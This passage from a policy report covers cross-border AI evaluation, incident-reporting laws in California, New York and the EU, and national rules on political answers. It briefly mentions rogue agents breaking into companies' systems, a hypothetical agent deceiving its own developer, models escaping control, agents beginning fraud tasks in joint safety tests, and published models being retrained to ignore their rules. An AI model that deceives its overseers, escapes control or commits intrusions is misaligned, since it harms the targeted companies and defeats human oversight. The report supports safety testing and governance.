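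The AI grader was often too lenient. In one set of 400 answers in Japanese, people rejected 81, while the AI grader rejected 41 of those 81 and no others. The model's answers were therefore acceptable about 80 per cent of the time according to people and 90 per cent according to the AI grader.

Human graders also disagreed. When the examiners asked how a rogue agent had learned to disable copyright protection, one model gave similar answers in English and French. The English grader found too little detail for anyone to use, but the French grader thought there was enough. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, rather than to the graders. Translation also changed the meaning of some questions. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds far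 more innocent.

National law also affected the results. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers under Canadian law and found that some prompts no longer tested for misuse. One concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016 but lasts in Britain until the end of 2035. A British examiner might have graded the same answer differently.

The third test covered agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages, using simulated tools to avoid real harm. Two AI graders judged the agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People counted that as a failure,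 but some AI graders let it pass because the agent had not finished.

The institutes also found that they had to settle in advance whether some tasks were harmful. One example was sending personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Countries with different privacy laws could reasonably disagree about that.

The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran a separate set of hacking exercises, in which an agent has to find hidden text. Most changes to the set-up had little effect on the success rate. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use produced almost no extra successes, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. More randomness in the output lowered the score of one of the two models, but Seah and colleagues name a different model from UK AISI. The sample was small, but the contrast with the fraud tests makes sense, because an agent either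 finds the hidden text or does not, and nobody has to judge its answer.

### Accepting another institute's result

These tests suggest that a score alone is a poor basis for recognition. An authority that receives a foreign result also needs the instructions, the settings and at least a sample of the answers, so that it can check the grading without repeating the whole test. Institutes could also grade samples of one another's transcripts, much as European medicine inspectors audit one another's inspectorates.

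Recognising another country's test results is hardest for weapons and hacking, where it matters most. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material on these subjects. That is sensible, because a published weapons test could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. But a government that cannot see the questions has to take the other institute's word for the result.

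In July 2026 the network, by then renamed NAAIMES, published its first common method, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. Examiners following it use the same grading criteria for every model, check AI graders against people, and record each change to the graders' instructions. It leaves out the interpretation of results and tests of agents, safeguards and how a model tends to behave, all of which an authority would need to apply a behaviour standard. Members plan to turn to agents next.

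The network's members take part on unequal terms. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects in Africa, found that in the second test Kenya neither chose the models nor defined the measures, and had no recorded right to repeat the evaluation. Kenya's role grew in the third test, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks, but its regulator would still depend on Singapore's tools and analysis.

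The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not listed as a participant in the second and third tests. It remains active in the network, and the third test used software that the American centre wrote for the hacking exercises. NIST, which houses that centre, said in February 2026 that the centre would continue to advocate for American interests in the network's discussions.

### A federal report in place of a state one

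California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains a clause on equivalence. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, even if it does not require any report to California. Once a developer declares to the Office that it intends to use the designated federal rule, it complies with the state duty by meeting the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it breaks Californian law. The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops being equivalent.

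California thus keeps control of the decision and requires nothing in return. The clause can also give legal force to voluntary federal guidance, because California can penalise a developer that chooses to comply through the guidance and then does not follow it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, has almost the same clause. It adds a duty to send the state copies of the federal reports, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident (New York State Senate). A federal rule with a ten-day deadline could therefore count as equivalent in California but not in New York. In that case, a company operating in both states would still have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline.

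Neither clause covers foreign rules. A report to the EU's AI Office does not replace one to California, even if it describes the same incident in more detail.

### One safety framework for three sets of rules

Both state laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar requirement. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can rely on it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties until harmonised standards exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined to in 2025.

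| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Act presumes serious risk above 10^25 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published, in detail | Sent to the AI Office, with a public summary if needed |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
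| Accepts outside rules on incidents | Equivalent federal rules | Equivalent federal rules | No |

A company can write most of this once. All three sets of rules require it to explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's files from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* requires a detailed account of how the developer "handles" them, so a document that satisfies New York should satisfy California too.

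SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons, from serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits with little human oversight, or from models that escape control. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, and companies must send the AI Office a report on each model before release. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally fall under the EU duties but under neither state law.

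The definitions of an incident also differ. If an agent broke into another company's network and did $10 million of damage but injured nobody, the breach would usually fall outside California's definition, unless the agent had deceived its own developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The EU code calls for serious cybersecurity breaches to be reported within five days.

Authorities also assess the same framework differently. California requires a developer to comply with the framework it wrote, so a vague one is easier to obey than a strict one. The AI Office can object that the framework itself is inadequate. Using one text for both can therefore save a company much of the drafting, but each authority still makes its own decision.

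### Voluntary promises in Washington and London

The American government has mostly relied on agreements with companies. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking ability of advanced American models, weeks after rogue agents had broken into companies' systems. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.

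Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

Other governments might accept these audits in place of their own, but only if they trust the auditors. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for evaluators' independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and payment should not depend on the findings. Evaluators should control what they publish and disclose how much access they had. Companies should also bring in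 several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

The last condition would help a foreign regulator most, because the regulator could examine the points on which two reports conflict. It can learn little from a single favourable report about how close the decision was. The payment problem is harder to fix, since the company still hires the auditor.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure outsiders' access produces useful results. The accord might produce good audits that other governments never see. It might also become the basis for law. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits. Those governments would have to decide whether an audit under the accord meets their requirements.

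On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" between governments in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

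The G20 would bring in China, India and Russia, which are not in the testing network. But it cannot bind its members and normally decides by consensus, which would push the text towards general principles. Kenya and Singapore, which did much of the work in the joint tests, are not G20 members in their own right. The compact also has no trade penalties like those in the proposal to certify countries, so a government that signed it and then ignored it would risk little more than embarrassment.

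Incident disclosure looks like the most promising area for common rules. Governments can agree on a reporting form and deadline without agreeing on what a chatbot may say, and they already have three versions to compare in the state laws and the EU code. Britain has little domestic law to offer as a model. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

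### What a chatbot may say about politics

China, the EU and the United States each have rules that touch on political speech, with very different purposes.

| | Provision | Where it applies | What it asks of political answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Article 4 of the Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Uphold "core socialist values"; do not undermine national unity or endanger the state |
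| EU | AI Act, Annex III, point 8 | Systems meant to influence votes | No required viewpoint; strict duties on risk and accuracy from December 2027 |
| United States | Executive Order 14319 (2025) | Language models that federal agencies buy | Be truthful and ideologically neutral |

China's rule can be tested the most precisely. Under technical requirements that its cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, a provider must test its model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of those on a second list, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. A provider therefore cannot pass by having its model refuse to discuss politics.

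The American order applies to government purchases, not to what companies offer the public, where constitutional protection of free speech limits what the government can demand. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, so people who support those policies may doubt that its standard is neutral.

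The EU's AI Act does not prescribe a chatbot's views, but other European laws make some statements illegal. Section 130 of Germany's criminal code, for example, makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust publicly in a way likely to disturb the peace. American law generally protects such speech. A developer can still easily comply with both countries' laws, because a chatbot that tells the truth about the Holocaust breaks neither.

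The same approach fails for questions about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A frank account would put a service at risk in mainland China, but refusing to give one would be hard to reconcile with the American order's demand for truthful answers to factual questions. A developer can instead offer different versions in different places or stay out of one market. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.

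Disagreements between countries over which answers are correct cross borders with models that anyone can download. In September 2025 the American centre at NIST reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. A Chinese laboratory could repeat the test, get the same counts, and still classify many of those answers as correct. Sharing transcripts, which settled the dispute over maths scores, would not resolve this disagreement.

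A state that objects to an answer can also block it. Reuters reported that in July 2025 a Turkish court restricted access to some content from Grok, xAI's chatbot, after it produced insults to President Erdoğan. Turkey did not need a treaty or another country's agreement. Blocking works less well against a model that people run on their own computers.

### The companies' own rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, each describing how the company's models should behave. Both documents come closer to a worldwide behaviour standard than anything governments have agreed, because they apply to the same models in many countries.

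The two companies agree on a good deal. Both forbid serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties, whatever the user's reasons. Both also want their models, by default, to present the main views on contested political questions fairly and not push the user towards one. A government seeking a common minimum on weapons could start from the weapons rule, because two competitors already say they accept it.

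But nobody outside the companies voted on these texts. A company can rewrite its own at any time, and a user in Peru gets whatever it decides. Under the 1958 vehicle agreement, by contrast, even a state that loses a vote gets six months' notice of a change. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can also change many of the defaults, so two chatbots based on one model may treat the same political question differently.

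Governments could use these documents without adopting their content. The EU code already asks a signatory to tell the AI Office how it intends its model to behave, including which topics it should refuse and how it should rank conflicting instructions. Examiners can then test whether the model behaves as described. This would work even where countries disagree about politics, because examiners in Kenya and France can both check a model against the company's description without sharing the company's values.

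A company that promised little would pass such a test easily, so the test is useful only alongside minimum requirements on dangers such as weapons. It also works best for models that run on the company's own computers. Once a company publishes a model's files, anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain the model to ignore the document, and an examiner's finding about the original may not apply to the copy people use.
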